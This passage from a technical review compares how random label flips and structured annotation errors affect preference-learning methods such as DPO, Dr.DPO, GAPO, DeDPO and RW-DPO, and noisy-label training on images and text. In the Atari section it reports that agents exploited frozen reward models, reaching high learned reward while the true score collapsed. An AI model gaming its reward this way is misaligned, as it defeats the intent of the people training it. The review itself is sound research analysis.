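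They also write that performance at 25% arbitrary noise matches the clean baseline. That holds on RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the score fell from 0.843 to 0.804. The drop may be due to chance, since the shift scores vary between 0.808 and 0.846 in no particular order, which suggests that single training runs differ by a few points.

### Human labels on Atari games

In control tasks, a program can check human labels against a reward that is known exactly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), from DeepMind and OpenAI, did this in Atari games, training agents that could not see the score. An annotator compared pairs of 1.7-second clips, a reward model learned from the comparisons, and that model rewarded the agent. The agents are long obsolete, but the comparison of human and simulated annotators is still useful.

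The simulated annotator preferred whichever clip earned more points. The human annotators were contractors with no background in reinforcement learning, told to judge only what the clip showed. Both labelled up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game. Human labels did better than simulated ones in one of the nine games, Beamrider, about as well in most of the others, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

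Ibarz and colleagues estimated that human annotators make mistakes 5 to 10% of the time. To test whether random mistakes could explain why agents did worse with human labels than with simulated ones, they trained new agents with a simulated annotator that erred at various rates. Error rates of 5 to 10% had little effect in most games, but Montezuma's Revenge was an exception. Random mistakes therefore explain part of the gap between human and simulated labels in that game, but little of it in Breakout and Pong.

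The remaining gap arose because annotators rewarded something other than the score. In Pong and Breakout they valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which did not lower the score, and the agent became passive. Annotators also liked clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the resulting reward trapped agents in repetitive behaviour.

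The reward model's loss assumed that 10% of answers were random, as in Christiano et al. (2017). This accounts for careless mistakes but not for a consistent preference for the wrong thing.

Consistent errors may do more harm than their share of the labels suggests when an agent is trained against a reward model, because the agent searches for whatever the model overrates. When Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents against them, agents in three games found behaviour that the model scored highly while the true score collapsed. Fresh labels during training prevented this, since annotators could mark down the new behaviour. DPO on a fixed dataset involves no such search, so this finding may apply to it only in part.

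The analysis of learned rewards had only one run per game with human labels, and Ibarz and colleagues don't explain what they counted as a mistake. If they counted every label that contradicts the score, human and random errors at the same rate did very different damage. If they left out cases where the annotator was pursuing another goal, the true rate of contradiction was higher than 10%.

### Human labels on a robot hand

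A newer comparison has far more label noise. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recordings of a simulated robot hand turning a pen, one of the Adroit tasks. People had labelled pairs of segments from the recordings. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of these labels contradicted the task's reward in the pen-human dataset and 55% in pen-cloned.

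If those errors were random flips, a rate of 60% would make the factor $1-2\eta$ equal to −0.2, and a learner would come to prefer the worse segment. Yet two of the three methods learned the task reasonably well.

| Method | Pen-human | Pen-cloned |
|---|---|---|
| DPPO | 76.3 | 75.1 |
| LiRE | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| FB-PbRL, from Yang and colleagues | 70.2 | 89.0 |

Yang and colleagues studied the effect of such noise by flipping labels at random on a different task, which uses a simulated four-legged robot called Quadruped. As the flip rate approached 50%, performance dropped and their method's lead shrank. They conclude that label quality is the main limit on their results with the pen. The Quadruped experiment is weak support for that conclusion, because it used a different kind of error on a different robot, and because the pen scores are far better than a flip rate of 55 to 60% would allow.

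One possible explanation is that the reward is a poor standard for judging the labels. People who watch a short segment may judge the grip or the progress of the pen, while the reward sums a score from every step. So a label can contradict the reward and still favour good behaviour.

The other possibility is that the labels matter little on this task. The recordings come from human demonstrations, and for the pen task Yang and colleagues list an extra training term that pushes the policy to copy the recorded actions. A policy that stays close to good recordings can do well even with wrong rewards. Yang and colleagues call this the "survival instinct" problem, and they ran most of their experiments outside D4RL, the collection that includes the Adroit recordings, to avoid it. Training on the same recordings with completely random labels would have shown how much the preferences contributed,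 but they report no such run.

### Reading real damage off a flip curve

In the control tasks, a random-flip curve underestimated the damage in some cases and overestimated it in others. In Breakout and Pong, it predicted little harm from 5 to 10% mistakes, but agents trained on human labels did clearly worse. On the pen tasks, it predicted a collapse that did not happen. The pen result is weaker evidence because the labels may have had little effect on the scores.

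The T5 experiments are consistent with this. They show that the curve for random flips also holds for errors on close calls, which leave the better response ahead on every kind of pair. A flip curve is probably a fair guide for a dataset whose errors are mostly of that sort. The researcher would have to count the errors already in the labels, because the T5 models' win rate fell much faster once the total noise rate passed 40%.

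When annotation errors favour long, confident or familiar answers, the damage depends on the error rate within each kind of pair, especially on whether that rate exceeds one half, so the overall noise rate is not enough to predict it. A flip curve does not show these separate rates, because random flipping adds the same error rate to every kind of pair.

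## Whether the methods that win under random flips win under structured errors

Tests with random flips can misjudge how much harm real errors do and still rank training methods correctly, and the ranking is mainly what a developer choosing a method needs. Three papers from 2026 each tested one set of methods under both random flips and structured errors. Each paper's own method came first, or close to it, under both. The older robust methods were less stable. Two of the papers tested Dr.DPO, and in both it beat plain DPO under random flips but lost to it under structured errors.

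### Labels from an AI judge of images

In *DeDPO*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) worked with diffusion models, which generate an image from a text prompt by removing noise step by step. DPO works the same way for these models, except that it uses how well the model removes noise from an image in place of the probability of a response.

They started from 5,000 pairs of generated images with human labels. They kept the human labels on 1,250 pairs and had Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that reads text and images, label the other 3,750. On a held-out sample, this judge agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. For comparison, they replaced the judge's labels with human labels and flipped 20% of them at random. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with each method and scored its images with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images.

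| Method | PickScore with Qwen's labels | PickScore with 20% random flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 21.71 | 21.49 |
| cDPO | 21.64 | 21.62 |
| Dr.DPO | 21.63 | 21.66 |
| IPO | 21.52 | 21.51 |
| DeDPO | 21.91 | 21.72 |

Plain DPO came last with random flips but beat all three robust baselines with Qwen's labels. The differences between methods are small, but even ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images (21.64) and DPO with 5,000 human labels (21.88) scored just 0.24 apart. DeDPO's score varied by about 0.01 over 15 runs with different random seeds, so most of the gaps are larger than that noise. IPO's lead of 0.02 over DPO under random flips is close to a tie.

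In Pham and colleagues' study, the three robust baselines scored almost the same with both sets of labels, within 0.03 points. DPO's score changed by 0.22, which accounts for nearly all of the reversal. The judge's errors hurt DPO less than the same share of random errors did, but hurt the robust methods about as much. These results do not support Pham and colleagues' conclusion that the robust baselines are unsuited to a judge whose mistakes are systematic.

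Two other results make DPO's score under random flips hard to interpret. Trained on the 1,250 human-labelled pairs alone, DPO reached 21.76, so the extra 3,750 labels lowered its score in both cases. When CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, supplied the extra labels, DPO scored 21.46. CLIP agreed with people only about half the time, no better than chance. Labels that are 80% correct should help much more than CLIP's, but DPO did about equally badly with both. Part of the reversal may therefore come from an unlucky training run.

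The judge's errors had a pattern. On prompts where Qwen and people disagreed, Pham and colleagues found that Qwen favoured images that matched the prompt's content and artistic style, but often failed to connect words such as "8k" or "hyper-detailed" with realistic texture. People strongly favoured realistic images, and often overlooked missing details or a photographic look where the prompt had asked for a painting. The analysis offers examples but no counts, and the instructions given to the judge may have caused some of the pattern.

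In some of these cases the judge was arguably right. If the prompt asks for a painting and the annotator picks the image that looks like a photograph, the human label ignores the prompt. This might explain why DPO coped better with Qwen's labels. Where Qwen disagreed with the annotator, it chose an image with some merit, while a random flip can mark an image as preferred even when it is worse in every respect.

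With the human labels fixed at about 1,250 pairs, plain DPO's score rose from 21.71 to 21.82 as the number of labels from the same judge, Qwen, grew from 3,800 to 8,800, then fell to 21.69 at 98,800. Random errors should matter less as labels accumulate, whereas a bias stays the same size, so bias in Qwen's labels could explain why the gain did not last. But the extra pairs also came from a noisier collection, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

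### Flips that favour shorter responses

*Learning Where It Matters*, which introduces a method called GAPO, simulated a length bias using Pythia-2.8B and HH-RLHF. A program selected pairs by response length and flipped labels so that shorter responses tended to win. A second set of runs used random flips. The experiment measured reward accuracy on test pairs, where guessing scores 50%.

| Labels flipped | DPO, random flips | Dr.DPO, random flips | GAPO, random flips | DPO, length flips | Dr.DPO, length flips | GAPO, length flips |
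|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 65.4 | 65.6 | 51.7 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 64.2 | 64.9 | 54.3 | 49.2 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 62.7 | 62.8 | 54.3 | 48.3 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 58.8 | 59.8 | 52.0 | 44.9 | 52.0 |

Under random flips, Dr.DPO beat DPO at every rate, and GAPO beat Dr.DPO by at most one point. With length flips at 10%, Dr.DPO was still ten points ahead of DPO. At 20% and above, it was five to seven points behind DPO, and at 40% it ranked more than half of the test pairs incorrectly. Random flips below 50% cannot cause this on average, because they shrink preferences without reversing them.

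DPO scored lower with 10% length flips than with 20 or 30%, which suggests that single runs can differ by a few points. Dr.DPO's 10-point lead at 10% may therefore be overstated. Its decline from 20% onwards is more convincing because it continues across three flip rates.

GAPO led at every rate up to 30% but tied DPO at 40%, where both scored two points above guessing. The same paper's test on a larger model, Mistral-7B, used only random flips.

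### What each method takes as a sign of a wrong label

Robust methods limit the influence of labels that may be wrong. They differ in the evidence they use to identify those labels, and their rankings change when that evidence no longer shows which labels are wrong.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model being trained assigns to the recorded label. Xu and colleagues express each pair's gradient weight in terms of $p$ for DPO, cDPO, rDPO and their own FA-DPO. The Dr.DPO row follows from that method's objective with the robustness parameter set to 1, and omits a rescaling that is the same for every pair in a batch. The last two columns assume a flip rate $\varepsilon$ of 20%.

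| Method | Weight | Model agrees with label ($p = 0.88$) | Model contradicts label ($p = 0.12$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $1-p$ | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| cDPO | $1-p-\varepsilon$ | −0.08 | 0.68 |
| rDPO | $1-p+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$ | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Dr.DPO | $p(1-p)$ | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FA-DPO | $\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)p}{(1-2\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon}(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.23 |

The last column applies to the Berlin pair when its label is swapped and the model already prefers the short, correct answer. It also applies when the label is right and the model is wrong, because the weights depend only on whether the model and the label agree. Dr.DPO cuts the weight of a contradicted label from 0.88 to 0.11, which helps if most contradicted labels are wrong and hurts if most are right.

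Dr.DPO reduces the influence of labels that the model contradicts. With random flips, these are mostly the right labels to discount, because a reasonably trained model contradicts wrong labels more often than correct ones. With length flips, Dr.DPO can reduce the influence of correct labels instead. Suppose the longer response is better in half of the pairs, and a program flips 20% of all labels, always from the longer response to the shorter. Now 70% of the labels favour the shorter response, and a model can easily learn to prefer short answers. Such a model contradicts the 30% of labels that favour the longer response, all of which are correct.

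Among pairs whose longer response is better, those with wrong labels make up 20% of the dataset and those with right labels make up 30%. Plain DPO would still tend to prefer the better response on these pairs. If Dr.DPO halves the influence of the contradicted labels, which here are the right ones, they count as only 15% and the wrong labels outweigh them. At a flip rate of 10%, the right labels would still outweigh the wrong ones after the same halving, 20% to 10%. This matches the experiment, in which Dr.DPO held up at 10% and did worse than guessing at 20%. However, this explanation is a reconstruction, because the experiment did not measure which pairs Dr.DPO discounted.

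cDPO and IPO both limit how far any label can move the model. cDPO's weight reaches zero when $p$ is $1-\varepsilon$ and then turns negative, so with a 20% flip rate the method stops the model from assigning any label a probability above 80%. IPO has a similar effect because it sets a fixed target for every margin. Both apply the same limit to every pair, which fits their nearly identical PickScores with Qwen's labels and with random flips. The limit reduces learning from correct labels, but it helps when labels contain blatant mistakes that would pull hard on DPO, and random flips produce many of those. If Qwen's disagreements with people were mostly debatable choices, the limit had less to protect against but still reduced learning from correct labels.

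GAPO gives less weight to pairs whose preferences are fragile. For each batch, it shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average margin fastest, and reduces the weight of pairs whose margins fall a lot. Margins fall more for pairs whose gradients are large or point the same way as the batch's average gradient. With length flips, the pull toward short answers is probably part of that average gradient, so GAPO may discount it, whereas Dr.DPO reinforces it.

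GAPO's weights are moderately related to label errors. With 20% random flips, 30.1% of labels were wrong in the fifth of pairs with the smallest weights, compared with 16.9% in the fifth with the largest. Most of the pairs with the smallest weights are therefore correctly labelled, and *Learning Where It Matters* warns against using the weight to classify labels as right or wrong.

**DeDPO.** DeDPO does not rely on the model's opinion at all. It uses the pairs that have both a human label and a label from the judge. For each of the other pairs, the training target is simply the judge's label, written as 1 or 0. For a pair with a human label $z$ and a judge's label $\hat z$, the target is

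$$\hat z + \frac{n_l + n_u}{n_l}\,(z - \hat z)$$

where $n_l$ is the number of pairs with human labels and $n_u$ the number without. With 1,250 and 3,750 pairs, the fraction is 4. If the two labels agree, the target is that label. If the human label is 1 and the judge's is 0, the target is 4, which means four times the loss for the human label minus three times the loss for the judge's.

The judge in the earlier length example is wrong on 70% of pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. Suppose there are 40 similar pairs of this kind, ten of them with human labels, and a label of 1 favours the better response. On the ten, the judge is wrong seven times, giving a target of 4 each time, and right three times, giving a target of 1 each time, for a total of 31. On the other 30 pairs it is right nine times, which adds 9. The average target over all 40 pairs is exactly 1, as it would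 be with perfect labels, even though the judge is usually wrong on these pairs.

A correction with a single flip rate treats every kind of pair alike, so it cannot adjust for errors that are more common in some kinds than in others. DeDPO's correction is also unbiased for random flips. But when flips are random, the errors found on human-labelled pairs don't help identify which similar pairs are wrong, and the few pairs with a target of 4 or −3 add noise to training. That may be why DeDPO scored 21.72 with random flips, slightly below the 21.76 that DPO reached on the human labels alone. With Qwen's labels, DeDPO scored 21.91, so the extra pairs did help.

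### Simulated comparisons with random, feature-dependent and clear-cut flips

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the ranking of methods hardly changed between random flips and structured errors. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and sets the probability of the recorded label to $wp + (1-w)(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability under DPO. At $w = 1$ the label counts as in DPO, at $w = 1/2$ it has no effect, and at $w = 0$ it counts as the opposite label. The reliabilities are estimated along with the model. A penalty for lowering $w$ keeps it at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label by more than a set amount.

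Luo and colleagues tested three kinds of flips on simulated data, without a language model. Each comparison consists of 10 or 50 numbers that stand for differences between two responses, and the true reward gap is a weighted sum of these numbers. They drew labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, flipped some of them, and had each method estimate the weights from 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons.

- Random flips affected 10 to 40% of labels.
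- Feature-dependent flips affected the same shares, but a flip became more likely as a feature unrelated to quality increased.
- Clear-cut flips affected only pairs with a large true reward gap (at least 3.5 in the table below), as when someone clicks the wrong button on an easy pair. They made up 5 or 10% of all labels.

The table gives two measures of error, both averaged over many runs. The angle, in radians, is measured between the estimated and true weights. The direction of the weights determines the order in which the model ranks responses. The relative error also includes errors in the size of the weights.

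| Method | Relative error: random | Relative error: feature-dependent | Angle: random | Angle: feature-dependent | Angle: clear-cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 | 0.383 | 0.591 | 0.150 |
| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.556 | 0.383 | 0.592 | 0.147 |
| Copas | 0.385 | 0.530 | 0.374 | 0.571 | 0.093 |
| Trimmed regression | 0.410 | 0.560 | 0.383 | 0.576 | 0.095 |
| Mean-shift | 0.393 | 0.545 | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.121 |
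| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 | 0.377 | 0.577 | 0.111 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 | 0.378 | 0.566 | 0.092 |

The Copas method (1988) assumes one flip rate for all labels and uses the same loss as FA-DPO with a single rate. Trimmed regression drops the labels that fit worst, and mean-shift gives each comparison an adjustable offset that can compensate for a wrong label.

RW-DPO had the lowest relative error and Copas the second lowest under both random and feature-dependent flips, while DPO had the highest. Measured by angle, Copas did best under random flips and RW-DPO did best under feature-dependent ones. On clear-cut flips, RW-DPO, Copas and trimmed regression were nearly tied, well ahead of DPO and rDPO. Trimmed regression gained the most from the change of test, since it was second to last by relative error under random flips.

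Under random flips, the robust methods estimated the size of the preferences better than DPO but barely improved on their direction. Theory predicts this for the symmetric, bell-shaped features that Luo and colleagues used in that test. A robust method's lead in relative error would therefore make little difference to which of two responses it ranks higher. With feature-dependent flips and skewed features, DPO also got the direction wrong, and RW-DPO reduced the angle between the estimated and true directions by about 4%.

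At a feature-dependent flip rate of 40%, even this small gain disappeared. DPO's angle was 1.016 radians, against 1.022 for RW-DPO and 1.037 for trimmed regression. All three are close to 60 degrees, and Luo and colleagues say that no method recovers the direction at that rate.

The stable ranking is weaker evidence for random-flip tests than it appears. These feature-dependent flips are concentrated in certain pairs, but each one reverses whatever label the pair already had. The labels therefore do not consistently favour responses with more of the feature, as they could if annotators preferred long or short answers. The simulation thus leaves out the condition under which Dr.DPO failed. RW-DPO could probably fail there too, because it starts from a DPO fit and treats labels that strongly contradict that fit as suspect. Its theoretical guarantees require the first fit to point in roughly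 the right direction, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that feature-dependent flips of a minority of labels can prevent this.

Their theory also shows which wrong labels a method can find from the labels alone. When flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, the best possible guess about whether a single label was flipped is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, even if the true reward gap $d$ is known. That is 27% at a gap of 1 and 3% at a gap of 3.5. In the simulations, RW-DPO flagged 70% of the flips when they could occur at any gap above 1.5, and 98% when they occurred only above 4.5. Methods that look for contradictions are therefore better suited to errors on pairs with large reward gaps. By contrast, Gao and colleagues' filter discarded close calls and helped only when the errors were on those pairs.

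The language-model test of RW-DPO, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, used only random flips. With 10 to 30% of the labels flipped, RW-DPO won 54.1% of comparisons with a DPO model trained on unflipped labels, and PLC-DPO won 54.0%. At most half of the labels that RW-DPO flagged were wrong, compared with 91% in the clear-cut simulation, so its ability to pick out wrong labels in simulated data may not carry over to text.

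### Flips that follow a rule the method can learn

In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO, which estimates a flip rate for each pair, on structured flips but not random ones. These experiments can still show how the older methods perform when errors depend on content.

The flips came from a rule that they built in three steps.

1. Set up a logistic model, of the same form as the one inside FA-DPO, that turns a pair's features into a flip probability.
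2. Adjust this model until the chosen share of pairs has a probability of at least 0.8.
3. Flip the label of every pair above that threshold and leave the others alone.

Xu and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features, to make the test less favourable to their own method. They removed pairs with nearly equal ratings from UltraFeedback, trained Pythia-1B on the rest, and measured accuracy on unflipped test pairs. All figures are percentages.

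| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 | 61.8 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 51.9 |
| cDPO | 67.2 | 62.6 | 59.0 | 56.7 | 53.9 |
| rDPO | 70.1 | 65.9 | 61.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| ROPO | 70.8 | 64.9 | 58.9 | 55.2 | 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 | 67.2 | 69.8 | 71.0 | 70.8 |

rDPO was the best of the older methods from 10 to 30% flips and the worst of all at 40%, below DPO and below guessing. The same happened on HH_Golden, a dataset with a much larger gap in quality between the two responses. There rDPO led DPO by about three points at 10% and trailed by about two at 40%. With $\varepsilon$ at 40%, rDPO's correction adds 2 to the weight of every pair, so a label that the model finds plausible and one that it strongly contradicts get weights of 2.12 and 2.88. Every label then pushes about equally hard. When flips are random, the wrong pushes cancel against right ones on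 similar pairs. In this test the labels above the threshold are all wrong, so on those pairs nothing cancels.

FA-DPO's accuracy was higher at 40% flips than at 10%, probably because of the rule used to flip labels. The rule flips every label inside one region of the feature space and none outside it. A method that finds the region can reverse those labels and correct nearly all the errors, and a larger region is easier to find. Human errors are unlikely to have such sharp boundaries. The rule also uses features that stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so the flips are concentrated in certain pairs but don't favour the longer response.

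Under random flips, the features would not help FA-DPO predict which labels were flipped. Its estimates should settle near one rate for all pairs, making it the Copas method, which did well in the simulations above. So FA-DPO would probably still beat DPO, but by much less than its 19-point lead here. Xu and colleagues found similarly large leads at 40% flips with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, where FA-DPO kept an accuracy of 78 to 79% and every other method fell to 67% or less.

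Win rates do not always rank the methods as accuracy does. On UltraFeedback with Pythia-1B, rDPO had a lower win rate than DPO at every flip rate, although its accuracy was higher at flip rates up to 30%. On HH_Golden, rDPO's win rate was far higher than DPO's at every flip rate from 10% up, reaching 54.1% against 26.9% at 40%. DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 56.4% to 64.7% when the flip rate increased from 20% to 30%. These shifts are larger than the sampling error of 1,000 prompts, so the choice of dataset and measure can change a ranking as much as the kind of error does.

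### How many rankings changed

Three of the papers ran the same methods under both random and structured errors. The table counts each robust method once per paper, by whether it beat plain DPO under random flips and lost to it under structured errors. For the simulations, the table uses average relative error as the measure and feature-dependent flips as the structured errors.

| Paper | Methods compared with DPO | Beat DPO under random flips, lost under structured errors | No change of side |
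|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 4 | cDPO, Dr.DPO, IPO | DeDPO |
| *Learning Where It Matters* | 2 | Dr.DPO, from 20% flips | GAPO (level with DPO at 40%) |
| Luo and colleagues | 7 | none | rDPO, cDPO, Copas, trimmed regression, mean-shift, PLC-DPO, RW-DPO |

Four of the 13 comparisons reverse. One of these, IPO's, depends on a lead of 0.02 PickScore points under random flips, so three is a safer count. Two of those three concern Dr.DPO, once with images and an AI judge and once with text and simulated flips. Seven of the nine that do not reverse come from one simulation whose errors do not favour any feature. In the two experiments whose errors leaned in some direction, four of six comparisons reversed. The overall share of reversals therefore reflects which errors researchers chose to simulate more than how often a random-flip ranking would mislead a developer.

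Two of the three papers simulated the structured errors. Only Pham and colleagues used labels from an actual judge, and their results also include an unexplained low score for DPO under random flips. They do not say how they tuned the three baselines. Their own method used information about which labels came from people to correct the others. Tuning could not give the baselines this advantage, because they are designed for a dataset with one source of labels and do not use that information.

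Unequal tuning may also explain RW-DPO's narrow lead in the simulations. Luo and colleagues tuned every method on held-out comparisons with correct labels, which a developer with noisy data would not have. They chose among 18 settings for RW-DPO and among three to seven for each baseline. When they limited RW-DPO to six settings, its relative error under random flips averaged 0.393, worse than Copas at 0.385 and level with mean-shift. Under feature-dependent flips it averaged 0.531, against 0.530 for Copas. The extra settings were enough to put RW-DPO first on relative error, although the six-setting version still had the lowest angle error under feature-dependent flips.

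Even under random flips, a baseline's rank varies from paper to paper. cDPO scored above DPO on images with 20% random flips. But when Luo and colleagues gave cDPO the true flip rate on Qwen2.5-1.5B, it did worse than DPO, winning 36.8% of comparisons on average against DPO's 40.7%. In their simulations, cDPO also had a larger relative error than DPO under both kinds of flips. This disagreement between papers is as large as some of the reversals between kinds of error, so a reversal found in a single paper with a single training run is weak evidence. Dr.DPO's fall below guessing is stronger evidence, because it grew steadily with the flip rate and because a method that distrusts contradicted labels should fail this way when most of those labels are right.

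## What image, text and code tasks showed when real errors replaced synthetic ones

Most of the structured errors in preference experiments come from rules researchers wrote, because nobody has a reliable list of the wrong labels in a released preference dataset. In some other tasks, people can check each label against a correct answer, so researchers can measure the real errors and compare them with random ones at the same rate. The image and text experiments below used networks from before 2025 that are small by current standards, so their accuracy figures matter less than how the results changed with the kind of error.

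### Wrong images from a web search

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, started from two image collections with reliable labels, Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). They searched Google Images for more examples of each class and paid three to five people per image to judge whether it belonged to that class, collecting about 800,000 judgements on 212,588 images. They then replaced a chosen share of the original images, from 0 to 80%, with search results that people had judged not to belong to the class, and kept the class label. In the comparison sets, they kept the images and changed the same share of labels to a random other class.

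The mislabeled web images usually resembled the class they were assigned to. A search for ladybugs returned flies and other insects, many of which belonged to none of the 100 classes. Some images were also easier to mistake for another class, since a Honda Civic looks like a Honda Accord from the side but not from the front.

Standard training was far more accurate with web errors than with random flips. A network trained from scratch on Stanford Cars with half the labels wrong reached 70.6% accuracy with web errors and 14.6% with flips. The robust methods improved on standard training less under web errors. On Mini-ImageNet at 50% noise, Jiang and colleagues' own method, MentorMix, added 16.3 points to standard training under random flips and 2.4 under web errors. MentorMix had added 3.4 points on the web version of the dataset before any errors were introduced, so its gain at 50% isn't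 evidence that it tolerates web errors.

The ranking of methods changed as well. The table gives percentage accuracy on Stanford Cars, averaged over the ten noise rates. "Fine-tuned" networks were first trained on ImageNet, a much larger dataset.

| Method | Fine-tuned, random flips | Fine-tuned, web errors | From scratch, random flips | From scratch, web errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.0 | 82.4 | 53.8 | 77.7 |
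| Dropout | 71.7 | 83.8 | 62.8 | 84.1 |
| Mixup | 73.1 | 85.0 | 64.2 | 82.5 |
| MentorNet | 75.9 | 82.6 | 56.8 | 78.9 |
| MentorMix | 78.2 | 86.9 | 67.7 | 83.6 |

MentorNet ignores high-loss images, on the same principle as ROPO's filter for preference pairs. Among the eight methods Jiang and colleagues compared in fine-tuning, it came second under random flips and sixth under web errors, where it was barely ahead of standard training. Dropout, which does not target label errors, beat MentorMix under web errors when the networks were trained from scratch.

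Stopping early also helped less with web errors than with random flips. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, the accuracy of a fine-tuned network fell from a peak of 80.9% to 50.5% by the end of training under random flips, but only from 80.3% to 72.9% under web errors. The table lists peak accuracies, which Jiang and colleagues found using correctly labelled test images. A developer with only noisy labels would not know when to stop.

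### CIFAR images relabelled by crowdworkers

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) studied errors made by human annotators rather than by web search. Wei and colleagues paid 747 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes whose original labels are almost all correct. Each image got labels from three workers, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong. Taking the majority label cut the error rate to 9%. For a harder test, they built a "worst" set that uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, which raised the rate to 40%. They also had one worker label each image of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and 40% of those labels were wrong.

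To see whether the errors depended on the picture as well as its class, they divided the images of each class into five groups by appearance and counted the labels each group received. Two groups of deer, for instance, received different mixtures of wrong labels. They then made synthetic labels with the same rates of confusion between classes, but chose the mislabeled images at random. The same share of trucks was labeled as automobiles, for example, but the trucks were picked at random. The human labels differed from these synthetic ones by far more than chance would explain.

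For a few CIFAR-100 classes, including pine trees, shrews and streetcars, workers chose one particular wrong class more often than the right one. In the earlier length example, a wrong majority on one kind of pair reverses the learner's preference. These classes are direct evidence that ordinary annotators can produce such a majority.

The next table gives test accuracy (%) for networks trained on the "worst" set and on synthetic labels with the same class confusions. The synthetic figures are Wei and colleagues' scores with human labels plus the gaps they report.

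| Method | Human labels | Synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 77.7 | 86.7 |
| Forward T | 79.8 | 86.9 |
| Peer Loss | 82.0 | 86.7 |
| Co-teaching+ | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| CAL | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| Divide-Mix | 92.6 | 92.9 |

Standard training lost nine more points to human errors than to synthetic ones. With synthetic labels, Co-teaching+ and CAL did slightly worse than standard training, so a researcher who ran only that test would have rejected both. With human labels, Co-teaching+ beat standard training by 5.6 points and CAL beat it by 7.7. CAL is designed for errors that vary from image to image, which fits its result. Forward T corrects the loss with an estimated table of class confusions, much as rDPO does with a single flip rate. It recovered only two points under human errors.

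Jiang and colleagues found real errors milder than synthetic ones and Wei and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies compared different things. Jiang and colleagues' random flips could label a truck as a frog, whereas Wei and colleagues' synthetic errors confused similar classes, and only the choice of which images to mislabel was random. Many of the web errors in Jiang and colleagues' study were pictures that belonged to none of the classes, which do not teach a network to confuse the classes in the test. The CIFAR result is also less general than the table suggests. On CIFAR-100, the gap for standard training was only 1.2 points, and five of the eleven methods did slightly better with human labels than with synthetic ones.

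### Imitated mistakes in how-to articles

*NoisywikiHow* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison for text. A model reads one step from a how-to article, such as "Check calories on food packaging", and picks the article's category from 158 options, here "Losing Weight". A program created the errors by keeping the label and swapping the step for a similar one from another category, starting with the steps that had the closest matches. For example, "Rinse off the paste using warm water", from an article on lightening skin, ended up under the label "Coloring Hair". Wu and colleagues call these errors real-world noise, but in this report's terms they are synthetic errors that depend on content.

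The table gives each method's gain over standard training, in percentage points, for BART, a language model from 2019–20.

| Method | 20% imitated errors | 20% random flips | 40% imitated errors | 40% random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | −0.02 | +0.89 | +1.34 | +1.35 |
| Data Parameter | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.13 | +0.15 |
| SR | −0.16 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +1.14 |
| Co-teaching | −0.46 | +1.08 | 0.00 | +1.26 |
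| CNLCU | −0.61 | +0.60 | +0.38 | +1.50 |
| SEAL | +2.55 | +2.52 | +2.78 | +3.31 |

At a 20% error rate, every method helped against random flips, but only SEAL clearly helped against imitated errors. Each accuracy score has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, and the gains for each type of error are measured against a single baseline run, so a lucky baseline would lower all of them. The results for Co-teaching are more convincing because it gained at least a point at all four flip rates from 10 to 60%, but at most 0.13 points against imitated errors.

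Co-teaching trains two networks, each of which picks low-loss examples for the other. Wu and colleagues plotted the losses early in training, with 40% of labels wrong. Under random flips, correctly and wrongly labeled examples formed separate groups that a loss threshold could tell apart, but with imitated errors the two groups overlapped closely. SEAL replaces each label with an average of the model's own predictions for that example. It performed best under both kinds of error at every error rate.

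Wu and colleagues also conclude that models generalise better with realistic errors than with random flips. They base this on 20-epoch training runs, in which accuracy fell less under imitated errors. In the shorter runs used to compare methods, standard training scored 54.6% under imitated errors and 55.7% under flips at a rate of 40%, and 49.8% against 51.5% at 60%. Imitated errors therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than flips at high rates, and did less harm only when training went on too long.

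### Wrong answers in the answer key

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes several answers to a question and a program rewards those that match an answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) challenged reports that wrong keys barely harm this training.

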